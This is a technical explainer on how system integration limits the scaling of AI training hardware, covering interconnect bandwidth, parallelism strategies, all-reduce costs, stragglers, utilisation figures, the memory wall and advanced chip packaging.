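# System integration as a limit on scaling up AI hardware

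## What a large AI computer consists of, and what integration means

A large AI computer consists of many thousands of processors working on a single calculation, usually the training of one model. These processors, called accelerators, are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), as do Meta and others under different names. Engineers rate an accelerator in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) it can perform in a second. A current accelerator can perform several thousand trillion per second.

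Even at that rate, a single accelerator would need centuries to train a large model. System integration is the work of making thousands of them function as one machine. They have to share memory, exchange data, draw power, shed heat and keep running when parts break. All of this reduces the performance of the chips below their rated level, and the loss may grow with the size of the machine. If it grows fast enough, adding more chips no longer increases computing power.

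### From the die to the site

NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, illustrates how the levels fit together. The smallest unit is the die, one piece of silicon. Two compute dies sit in a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most software treats the package as one GPU. Two GPUs share a board with an ordinary processor (a CPU), which feeds them data and schedules their work. Two boards make a tray, and 18 trays go into a rack along with switches that connect each of the 72 GPUs to every other. The rack is the scale-up domain, the group of accelerators with the fastest links between them. NVIDIA calls these links NVLink. A slower switched network, the scale-out network, joins racks into a cluster, and longer links join buildings and sites.

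| Level | What it joins | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 2 compute dies, 288 GB of HBM | 19.2 TB/s between a GPU and its memory |
| Board | 2 GPUs, 1 CPU | 1.8 TB/s between the CPU and the GPUs |
| Rack | 72 GPUs | 3 TB/s per GPU |
| Cluster | Many racks | 0.45 TB/s per GPU |

The bandwidths come from NVIDIA's current specifications, and those for links count both directions together. The memory and rack bandwidths are a little below the 22 TB/s and 3.6 TB/s that NVIDIA announced in January 2026. Bandwidth falls by a factor of more than six from the GPU's own memory to the rack, and again from the rack to the cluster.

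A Rubin GPU has a peak of 4×10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that rate, it can perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its own memory, and nearly 18,000 in the time it takes to receive one byte over the scale-out network. If the software does fewer operations than that per byte, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

Delay also grows with distance, even inside a single GPU package, so the smallest level of the machine does not behave quite like one processor. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the B300, a GPU of the previous generation that also has two dies. Reading from memory took about 295 nanoseconds on the same die's side and 489 on the other side. Long streams of data crossed between the dies at about 73% of the local rate.

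Delays between packages are in microseconds. On servers with eight B200 GPUs each, *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured 2.0 to 4.2 microseconds for a 512-byte transfer within a server and 16 to 20 between servers. The size of this gap depends a good deal on the measurement method. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, timed 64-byte transfers from the CPU side for *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) and got 3.33 microseconds over NVLink and 2.8 to 3.7 over InfiniBand, a common scale-out network. The gap in bandwidth is clearer. On the B200 servers, each GPU had 900 GB/s in each direction within a server and 50 GB/s between servers.

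Larger machines have more layers of switches and longer cables. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks is 7 times the delay within a rack if the racks are in the same zone of a building, 15 times if they are in different zones, and 30 times if they are in different buildings. The links between zones, and those between buildings, can carry only about 36% of the traffic that the GPUs beneath them in the network could send.

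Meta's own MTIA 300 accelerator shows the same pattern as NVIDIA's hardware, with 800 GB/s within a 16-chip rack and 200 GB/s beyond it. *HCCL* (2026) reports tests in which exchanges inside one rack reached up to 940 GB/s of the combined 1,000 GB/s, and the rate dropped towards 200 GB/s once a job spanned more than one rack.

### One training step

Training repeats a cycle called the training step. Each step begins with a batch of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies them by large matrices of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and the last layer predicts each next token. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error. Accelerators that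 worked on different parts of the batch then add up their gradients, and an update rule called the optimizer adjusts the parameters. In synchronous training, the usual kind, no accelerator starts the next step until all have finished the current one.

Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, plus a smaller amount that depends on the length of the text. The forward pass uses 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses 4, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the parameters and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*).

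*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step in Meta's large training jobs takes about 20 seconds. A 90-day run at that pace has nearly 400,000 steps, and the whole machine has to exchange data on time in every one.

### Four ways to divide the work

What the accelerators send each other depends on how engineers have divided the model and the batch among them.

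**Data parallelism** gives each group of accelerators a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples. The copies need to synchronize only at the end of each step, when they sum their gradients in an all-reduce, which leaves every participant with the total. Summing one number across N participants takes at least N − 1 messages to give one participant the total, and N − 1 more to send it to the rest. For each number summed, a participant therefore receives an average of at least 2(N − 1)/N messages, which is just under two when N is large. For a model of 400 billion parameters, with gradients of two bytes each, each copy receives about 1.6 terabytes per step, divided among the accelerators that hold it.

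**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices within a layer across accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of a sum, and an all-reduce adds the parts to produce the layer's result. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and the next multiplication cannot start until the all-reduce finishes.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different accelerators. Each stage sends its intermediate results to the next, and in the backward pass each sends gradients to the previous one. These messages are modest in size. The drawback is idle time, since the last stage must wait for the first piece of the batch to reach it.

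**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks (experts) and each token uses only a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators. At every such layer, the accelerators send tokens to their experts and then send the results back. Every accelerator may therefore send data to every other, in amounts that depend on the text.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are no other ways. Engineers can cut up a single matrix multiplication only along the batch or along the dimensions of the layer. Anything further means giving different multiplications to different accelerators, and those belong either to different layers or to different experts. (Splitting a long text across accelerators, which is also common, counts here as data parallelism with some extra communication.)

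Large runs combine several of the four kinds of parallelism and match them to the levels of the machine. Si and colleagues report that Meta keeps tensor parallelism on the fastest links because its communication is often fully exposed, meaning the arithmetic units wait while the data moves. Pipeline and expert parallelism can overlap part of their communication with other work. Data parallelism moves the most data, but its communication overlaps well with other work, so it can use the slowest links, including those between buildings.

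### How inference differs

Inference, the use of a trained model, has no backward pass or gradients. Its two phases have opposite needs. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode), because each new token depends on the one before.

*MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) gives a simple formula for each. Prefill time is 2 FLOP per parameter per prompt token, divided by the arithmetic rate the hardware achieves. Decode time per token is the model's size in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, because the accelerator has to read all the parameters again for each token. For a model of 70 billion parameters (140 GB at two bytes each) on one Rubin GPU, a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs at least 0.35 seconds of arithmetic. Each token of the answer needs 7.3 milliseconds of reading from memory and only 0.035 milliseconds of arithmetic.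 Serving many users together lets them share each reading of the parameters, but decode still depends on memory much more than prefill does, so SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, regards expensive HBM as largely wasted on prefill.

Splitting a model across several GPUs shortens the time spent reading it from memory, but adds an all-reduce to the path of every token. These messages are small, so latency matters more than bandwidth. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) cut the time for a small all-reduce among four GPUs from 11 microseconds to 2.37, and the time between tokens fell by 8.7% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

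Inference is easier to scale than training, though. The GPUs that serve one copy of a model typically fit within one scale-up domain, and different copies can answer different users without exchanging data. An operator can therefore serve roughly twice as many people by installing twice as many racks. A single training run can't be scaled up by adding independent copies, and most of the argument about limits is about training.

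### Counting what is lost

Two ratios describe how much of a training machine's nominal power goes into the model. The first is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

This measure counts only the model's own calculations. It excludes the repeated work that occurs when training software discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again, as it often does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). A recent run on B300s reached only 21% in steady running, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

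A chip with a lower MFU can still do more useful arithmetic. At 40% MFU, an H100 does about 400×10^12 useful FLOP/s, out of a peak of 989×10^12. In the B300 run, each chip did about 470×10^12 at 21% MFU, calculated against a peak of 2,250×10^12. The runs used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison of the chips, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing MFU across generations, because MFU also falls when peak arithmetic improves faster than memory and links.

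The second ratio is effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a job makes progress that it keeps. In synchronous training, a single failure stops the whole job until it restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for effective training. They raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected part of the machine.

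Multiplying everything together gives

useful rate = number of accelerators × peak rate × MFU × effective training time

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly that of an H100), has a nominal rate of 10^20 FLOP/s. With an MFU of 40% and an effective training time of 80%, its useful rate is 3.2×10^19 FLOP/s, about a third of the nominal rate. Over 90 days that comes to about 2.5×10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model of 400 billion parameters on some 100 trillion tokens. This example is somewhat generous, because the 40% comes from Llama runs on about 16,000 GPUs and may not hold at six times the size. The calculation should also count each loss only once. In the B300 run, slow steps after restarts lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%, so a calculation that uses 18% should not also deduct those steps from the effective training time.

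### The claim, and what it leaves out

The claim that integration limits AI hardware is about the last two factors, MFU and effective training time. According to this claim, both fall as the number of accelerators rises, so each addition to the machine contributes less than the one before.

By Meta's figures, a job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time on productive work. With the same method of recovering from failures, a job on 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time productively, so at equal MFU, three times the hardware would do only about 1.4 times the work. With improved recovery, it would do 2.6 times the work. Communication losses may be harder to reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, with H100-era technology and a three-month limit, data movement begins to seriously lower utilisation at about 10^28 FLOP, some forty times the compute of the run in the example.

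Shortages of chips, electricity or money limit the first factor instead. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt site can power about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, however well the builders integrate them. One way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to imagine giving a laboratory twice as many accelerators, and the power to run them, for free. If its training runs would then go almost twice as fast, supply is the constraint, whereas if they would go only slightly faster, the constraint is integration.

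This distinction is not exact. Switches, cables and pumps use money and power that could have gone to more accelerators, so integration also reduces the number of accelerators in the machine. The formula also covers only the time from the first day of the run, so it leaves out the months that a new system may spend installed but not yet working.

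## Why adding processors brings diminishing returns

As a training machine grows, each accelerator tends to spend more of every step exchanging data or waiting, and less doing arithmetic. How quickly this happens depends largely on whether the work grows with the machine. Two laws of parallel computing describe the two cases.

### Fixed work and growing work

Gene Amdahl's law, from 1967, applies to a fixed amount of work. Suppose a fraction s of a calculation can only run on one processor at a time, and the rest divides perfectly among N processors. Then

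speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of a job cannot be split among processors, 1,000 processors finish it 91 times faster than one, and no number of processors can finish it more than 100 times faster.

John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. If the serial part takes a fraction s of the time on the large machine, and does not grow with the problem, then

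scaled speed-up = s + (1 − s)N

With s = 1% and 1,000 processors, the machine does 990 times as much work as one processor could do in the same time.

Training can follow either law, because the work in a step is proportional to the number of tokens in the batch. If engineers add accelerators but keep the batch fixed (strong scaling), each accelerator processes fewer tokens and Amdahl's law applies. If they enlarge the batch in proportion (weak scaling), each accelerator does as much arithmetic per step as before and Gustafson's law applies. Weak scaling uses the hardware much more efficiently, but it is only worthwhile up to the critical batch size, beyond which adding tokens to each step speeds up training little further. Both laws overestimate the speed-up in a training cluster because they leave out the time processors spend communicating, which can grow with the number of processors.

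### The time an all-reduce takes

The simplest way to sum gradients across N accelerators is to arrange the accelerators in a ring. Each accelerator cuts its S bytes of gradients into N equal pieces and sends one piece to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each accelerator holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every accelerator has all of them. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this sequence in NCCL, the library that most NVIDIA systems use for collective operations.

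Each of the 2(N − 1) rounds moves S/N bytes over a link of bandwidth B and adds a fixed delay α. The total, which Reddi gives in the same form, is

time = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B + 2(N − 1)α

The bandwidth term barely changes with the size of the ring, but the delay term grows in proportion to it.

If a model has 70 billion parameters with two-byte gradients, and each copy is split across eight accelerators, each accelerator holds 17.5 GB of gradients. At 100 GB/s, the bandwidth term is about 0.35 seconds. With a delay of 5 microseconds per round, the delay term is about 10 milliseconds for 1,024 participants and about 1 second for 100,000. The two terms are equal when N = S/(Bα), or 35,000 participants in this example. In larger rings, shorter delays would help more than faster links.

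Five microseconds is realistic, since Hu and colleagues put the delay per hop at about 6 microseconds for the NCCL protocol that handles large messages. A second NCCL protocol has a delay of about 1 microsecond. It attaches a four-byte flag to every four bytes of data so the receiver can use the data immediately, but it reaches only 25 to 50% of peak bandwidth and so suits only small messages. A third protocol has a delay of about 2 microseconds and reaches 95% of peak bandwidth on hardware that can write 128 bytes in one uninterrupted operation.

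Training on 100,000 GPUs doesn't require a ring of that size, however. In their test on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues ran 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs. Every GPU summed its gradients only with the GPUs in the same position in the other 11 copies. For a ring of 12, the delay term is about a tenth of a millisecond at 5 microseconds per round, and only a few milliseconds even if the delay between buildings is 30 times as long. The disadvantage of this layout is that thousands of GPUs have to exchange data within each copy.

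### Trees, and why rings survive

A tree shortens the delay by combining sums in parallel. Accelerators at the bottom send their gradients to a parent, which adds them up and sends the result to its own parent. The total then travels back down. A binary tree with 100,000 accelerators has about 17 levels, so the data passes through 34 hops instead of 200,000, and the delay term falls from 1 second to about 0.17 milliseconds.

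In a single tree, half the members are at the bottom and have nothing to forward, so much of their bandwidth is idle. NCCL therefore runs two trees at once, arranged so that no member forwards data in both. The benefit is still mainly for small and medium-sized messages, according to *Snoopie* (2026), and NCCL switches between rings and trees depending on the load.

In theory, a method can achieve both low delay and low traffic. Träff (2024), in *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms*, gives one whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, and which moves no more data than a ring. However, Jeaugey (2025), in *PAT*, points out that in the best-known logarithmic methods, both the distance and the amount of data double in each round. In the last round, every participant sends half of the total data to its most distant partner, often through several layers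 of switches. On large networks, this round frequently runs many times slower than the theory predicts. Jeaugey's own method sends a little data far away first and larger amounts nearby later, but it needs more rounds as messages outgrow its buffers.

This matters most for *sharded* data parallelism, now a common way to save memory. Sharding gives each accelerator only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer data. Just before a layer runs, an all-gather collects the layer's parameters from all the slices. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter sums the gradients and leaves each accelerator with its own slice of the total. These operations are the two halves of a ring all-reduce, and until version 2.23, NCCL could perform them only with rings. Rather than wait for that version, Meta's engineers took logarithmic methods from older scientific supercomputers and added them to the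 company's own library, as Si and colleagues describe.

### Hiding communication behind arithmetic

Communication adds no time if it happens while the arithmetic units are busy. The backward pass computes the last layer's gradients first, so the accelerators can exchange and sum them while computing the gradients of the layer before. Only communication that continues after the arithmetic has finished adds to the training time.

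In the 70-billion-parameter example, the backward pass needs 4 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes eight H100s about 88 microseconds per token at 400×10^12 useful FLOP/s each. To cover 0.35 seconds of communication, each copy of the model therefore needs about 4,000 tokens per step. 100,000 accelerators would hold 12,500 copies, so the whole batch would need about 50 million tokens. With a smaller batch, the backward pass would be too short to overlap with the whole all-reduce.

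Some transfers, such as the all-reduces of tensor parallelism, are hard to overlap with computation even when there is plenty of it. The gradients of the model's first layer are also hard to overlap, because they are ready only at the end of the backward pass, when little computation is left.

Communication that overlaps with arithmetic also takes up some of the hardware that arithmetic needs. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, and NCCL's all-reduce occupies four of them. Salpekar and colleagues reduced this to two. Expert parallelism takes far more. In NVIDIA's tests for *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a popular library for exchanging tokens between experts occupied 20 multiprocessors per GPU, and matrix multiplications became roughly 20% less efficient.

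### Waiting for the slowest member

In synchronous training, each step takes as long as its slowest worker. Suppose each of 100,000 workers is slow, independently of the others, in one step out of 100,000. The chance that no worker is slow in a given step is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of steps are slow. If a slow worker takes twice its usual time, the job takes 63% longer, even though each worker on its own would lose only 0.001% of its time. With 1,000 equally reliable workers, only 1% of steps would be slow.

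Real stragglers are less random than this. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They used detailed timings to simulate how long each job would have taken if all operations of the same type had run at the same speed. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours.

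Within an affected job, most steps were slow by about the same amount, which suggests a persistent cause. Faulty or misconfigured machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7% of the affected jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. The usual problem was an uneven division of work. The last stage of a pipeline calculates the prediction error as well as running its share of layers, and in one test this extra calculation took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Uneven text lengths were another cause. Each layer compares tokens with one another in a step called attention, which takes time proportional to the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of this work as 32 texts of 1,000. Pauses while the software freed unused memory also delayed some jobs.

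Lin and colleagues found no clear link between the size of a job and its slowdown, but their comparison understates the effect of size because engineers at ByteDance watch the largest jobs closely and tune them better than the rest. The company had more network capacity than it needed, and slow communication caused little of the waste. Much of the loss is avoidable. Dividing the layers by hand, for example, made one test job 9.9% faster.

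### Measurements on up to 2,048 GPUs

The best-known measurements of diminishing returns come from *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on servers with eight H100s each. They ran 60 steps per configuration and averaged their measurements over the last 50.

The weak-scaling test used a 7-billion-parameter model and sharded data parallelism alone, with each GPU processing two 4,096-token texts per step. Up to 128 GPUs, communication mostly overlapped with computation. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs processed only about 10 times as many tokens per second. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because a waiting GPU draws almost as much power as a busy one. The GPUs therefore processed about a third fewer tokens per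 unit of energy.

The strong-scaling test held the batch at 32 texts. MFU fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32, even with the best layout at each size, so 16 times the hardware did less than six times the work. The test is extreme, though, because on 32 servers each GPU had only about 512 tokens' worth of work per step.

Faster chips made the problem worse. On the same task, with the best layout for each generation, MFU was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s, the next generation. The H100's arithmetic is more than three times as fast, but its NVLink bandwidth is only 50% higher, so computation finishes sooner and overlaps with less of the transfer time.

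A better layout recovered much of the loss. On 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% and power draw by about 30 watts per GPU. If the 53% was relative to the same run that had lost 37%, throughput per GPU returned to within about 5% of the 128-GPU level. Tensor parallelism adds communication, but it also makes the groups that gather parameters smaller. If four GPUs in a server share each layer, a group has 512 members instead of 2,048, and the new traffic stays on NVLink. The paper's 37% is therefore best read as the loss from one simple layout, running on a version of NCCL that had only ring algorithms for the operations that mattered.

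### Software remedies

Most remedies reduce one of the quantities in the all-reduce formula or hide the remaining communication time. Mixed parallelism reduces N, as in the 2,048-GPU test, and assigns the most demanding exchanges to the links with the highest B. NVIDIA's engineers used expert parallelism to train DeepSeek-V3, a 685-billion-parameter model, with its experts spread over 64 GPUs. Before optimization, exchanging tokens took around 20% of the training time when the GPUs were in one rack connected by NVLink, and 40 to 60% when they were in separate H100 servers.

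Sharding works best at an intermediate scale. Sharding across the whole machine saves the most memory but needs very large groups of accelerators, while large models are too big to copy in full onto every accelerator. Meta compromised with 12 copies, using sharding inside each copy and a small all-reduce between them. Salpekar and colleagues wanted more and smaller copies so that a failure would disable less of the machine, but each copy must hold the model's entire state, so memory limits the number of copies to between 10 and 20.

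For mixture-of-experts models, better scheduling brings the largest gains. The software divides a batch into small portions called micro-batches, then runs the forward pass of one alongside the backward pass of another. While one portion's tokens travel between GPUs, the arithmetic units work on the other portion. The software also splits the backward pass in two. It first computes the gradients that the next exchange needs, then uses the parameter gradients, which are not urgent, to fill gaps in the schedule. On H100s, a more efficient exchange library had already reduced communication for DeepSeek-V3 to 30 to 40% of each step, and this scheduling lowered the exposed part, which does not overlap with computation, to under 5%. The gain in speed is smaller than those figures imply because matrix multiplication becomes less efficient.

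Lower-precision messages reduce S. Sending 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the bandwidth term but does not change the delay term. Rounding errors can destabilise training, so engineers keep the more sensitive calculations at higher precision. Converting between formats also takes some time.

Better communication software can reduce delay and raise the usable bandwidth on the same hardware. NCCL normally copies data into a buffer before sending it, and out of another buffer on arrival. Si and colleagues found that this copying could double the time a transfer between servers takes. Meta's library sends data directly from its original location in memory. This and other changes shortened training steps for Llama 4 by up to 12%.

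### Utilisation in larger runs

Published figures for H100s now cover scales from about a hundred to about a hundred thousand GPUs. They come from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Salpekar and colleagues (2026). One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

| Run | H100 GPUs | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 | 558 | 56% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | About 8,000 | 430 | 43% |
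| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | About 16,000 | 400 | 41% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 98,000 | 450 | 45% |

The two Llama 3 rows are the closest to a controlled comparison. Meta doubled the number of GPUs and kept the batch the same, so each copy of the model had half as much work per step. MFU fell by two percentage points, and throughput rose to about 1.9 times its earlier level. This is strong scaling, which Fernandez and colleagues also tested. MFU collapsed in their test, but Meta's model was much larger and each GPU had far more work.

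The 98,000-GPU result suggests that good layouts can keep communication losses roughly level well beyond that size. Each GPU was only about a fifth slower than in the 128-GPU run, and faster than in the Llama 3 runs. But this was one short test, on a dense model (one without experts) of several trillion parameters, which gives each GPU plenty of arithmetic to do during data transfers. Salpekar and colleagues do not state the number format. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic, whose peak on an H100 is twice the 16-bit peak, the true utilisation was about 23%.

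The choice of which operations to count can affect reported MFU as much as differences between machines do. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GPUs whose reported MFU rose from 26% to 33% when the calculation included the repeated forward pass. Even a single chip can't realistically reach 100%. *Deep Ignorance* cites an estimate that an H100 can sustain at most about 795 TFLOP/s on matrix multiplication, or 80% of its rated peak, so some of the shortfall in every row is unrelated to integration.

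The same is true of the low figures from newer systems, such as the 21% on B300s in *Beam Model Technical Report*. That model activates only some of its parameters for each token, and small experts keep a GPU's arithmetic units less busy. NVIDIA measured that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the remaining time is spent sorting tokens and starting many small operations, which would also slow down each GPU in a small cluster.

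## Joining processors and memory in one package

Even a single accelerator often waits for data, because its arithmetic units can process data much faster than its memory can supply it, a gap engineers call the memory wall. To narrow this gap, they mount the memory in the same package as the processor. That package has become one of the hardest parts of the machine to build.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

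The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses this number to set an upper limit on speed:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, this limit rises with intensity and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is where intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. At lower intensities, the arithmetic units wait for memory.

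| Accelerator | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 590 |
| GB200 | 5,000 TFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 625 |
| Rubin | 17,500 TFLOP/s | 19.2 TB/s | 911 |

The first two rows use figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and the third uses NVIDIA's current specifications. NVIDIA rates the GB200 at twice the 8-bit speed shown here, but that rating assumes half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, which the chip can skip.

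The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth isn't growing in every number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio of the two rose from 295 FLOP per byte on the H100 to 313 on the GB200, then fell to 208 on Rubin, because NVIDIA put most of Rubin's extra arithmetic into 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Training usually has enough intensity for its main calculations. Suppose a layer multiplies T tokens by a matrix of n × n parameters, with one byte per number. That takes 2Tn² FLOP and moves n² bytes of parameters, Tn bytes of inputs and Tn bytes of outputs, so

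arithmetic intensity = 2T ÷ (1 + 2T/n)

If T and n are both 8,192, the intensity is about 5,500 FLOP per byte, six times what Rubin needs. The smaller steps between matrix multiplications, such as rescaling the numbers in a layer, may do only one operation per byte. Rubin could run such a step at no more than 19 TFLOP/s, about 0.1% of its 8-bit peak. These steps are one reason a chip's MFU is below 100%.

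### How many requests keep a chip busy

Decode, the phase of inference that produces an answer token by token, has very low intensity. At one byte per parameter, the chip performs only 2 FLOP per request for each byte it reads. A GB200 chip needs 625 FLOP per byte, so it must serve about 310 requests at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. With a single request, it uses 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. The threshold is about 295 requests for an H100 and 455 for Rubin.

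Up to that point, serving extra users adds very little time. A GB200 chip takes 8.75 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, whether it then computes the next token for one user or for 300.

Mixture-of-experts models need more requests. If each token uses one in 32 of the experts, the average expert receives one in 32 of the tokens, so it takes about 10,000 requests to give each expert 310 tokens. Operators can reach that number by spreading the experts across a rack, so that each GPU reads only a few experts and receives tokens from the whole rack's users. With 72 GPUs, 10,000 requests come to about 140 per GPU.

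Memory capacity can run out before a chip reaches the corner. For each conversation, the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which the chip must reread for each new token. Most requests cannot share a cache. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token at one byte per number, or 1.6 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A GB200 chip has 186 GB of usable memory, so after loading the 70 GB model, it has room for about 70 such conversations, less than a quarter of the 310 needed to reach the corner. Reading the entire memory at each step then takes 23 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a tenth of that.

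Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, call the memory wall the most important constraint on AI. That is fair for decode but too strong for training with large matrices.

According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth grows two to three times with each generation, but memory latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, has not improved. Latency becomes the main source of delay when a system tries to produce a token in less than a millisecond.

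### When a model does not fit

Even when one chip would be fast enough to run a large model, the model often has to be split across many chips because one doesn't have enough memory. Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters takes 810 GB at two bytes each, and a server with eight H100s has 640 GB. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) point out in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* that the model barely fits on a server of H200s, a version of the same chip with more memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need at least 35 Rubin GPUs to hold its parameters at one byte each, not counting the memory for conversations.

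Training a model takes several times more memory than running it. A common method stores 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. For 405 billion parameters, that comes to 6.5 TB, the memory of about 80 H100s or 23 Rubin GPUs. Intermediate results from the forward pass take additional space. When a model is spread across that many chips, they must exchange data at every step, so a shortage of memory in each package causes communication losses between packages.

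### Why the memory sits beside the processor

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets its speed from a large number of connections. Each stack consists of several memory dies connected by vertical conductors that run through the silicon. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data lines, so the eight stacks in a Rubin package have 16,384. At 10 gigabits per second per line, the eight stacks together deliver 20.5 TB/s.

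Rubin CPX, a cheaper inference chip that NVIDIA announced in September 2025, was to use ordinary graphics memory mounted on a circuit board. Its 512 lines would each run at 32 gigabits per second, over three times as fast as HBM4's, but together they would carry only 2 TB/s. A circuit board has no room for 16,000 lines between a processor and its memory, and driving signals over longer wires takes more energy per bit. Connecting that many lines therefore requires placing the processor and memory millimetres apart, on a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board's.

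This base is the interposer, a thin layer under the dies that connects them. It has to be large because the compute dies are already as large as they can be. A lithography machine, which prints the circuits, can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once (26 × 33 mm), an area known as the reticle limit. A designer who wants more silicon must join several dies. Memory stacks have to line up along the edges of the compute dies, so adding dies also makes room for more memory.

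TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, calls its packaging technology CoWoS. The first version, in 2016, had an interposer of 1.5 reticles with four HBM stacks, and by 2025 the same type had reached 3.3 reticles with eight stacks, according to TechPowerUp. Each of these interposers is a single piece of silicon, which TSMC prints by stitching together several exposures. Patel, Chu and Nishball put the practical limit at about 3.5 reticles, because large, thin pieces of silicon are brittle and the stitching adds cost.

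A newer type, CoWoS-L, replaces the slab with an organic material (a kind of plastic) and embeds small pieces of silicon called bridges where the wiring must be densest. The organic layer isn't brittle, so the package can be made even larger. The disadvantage is that its materials react differently to heat.

### What breaks as packages grow

Silicon expands about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and the organic materials in a package expand roughly 15. An interposer of 5.5 reticles is about 70 mm across. If an organic layer of that width cools by 200 degrees after soldering, it shrinks about 0.17 mm more than silicon would. The layers are bonded and cannot slide, so the package bends. The finest connections are hundredths of a millimetre apart, so a small bend can break some of them or stop them from forming.

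Heat also stresses the package during use, because each cycle of warming and cooling strains the joints. The rated power of one GPU rose from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,200 watts for the GB200. The memory stacks sit next to this heat, and memory cells lose their charge faster when hot. Memory faults are also a common reason for training runs to stop.

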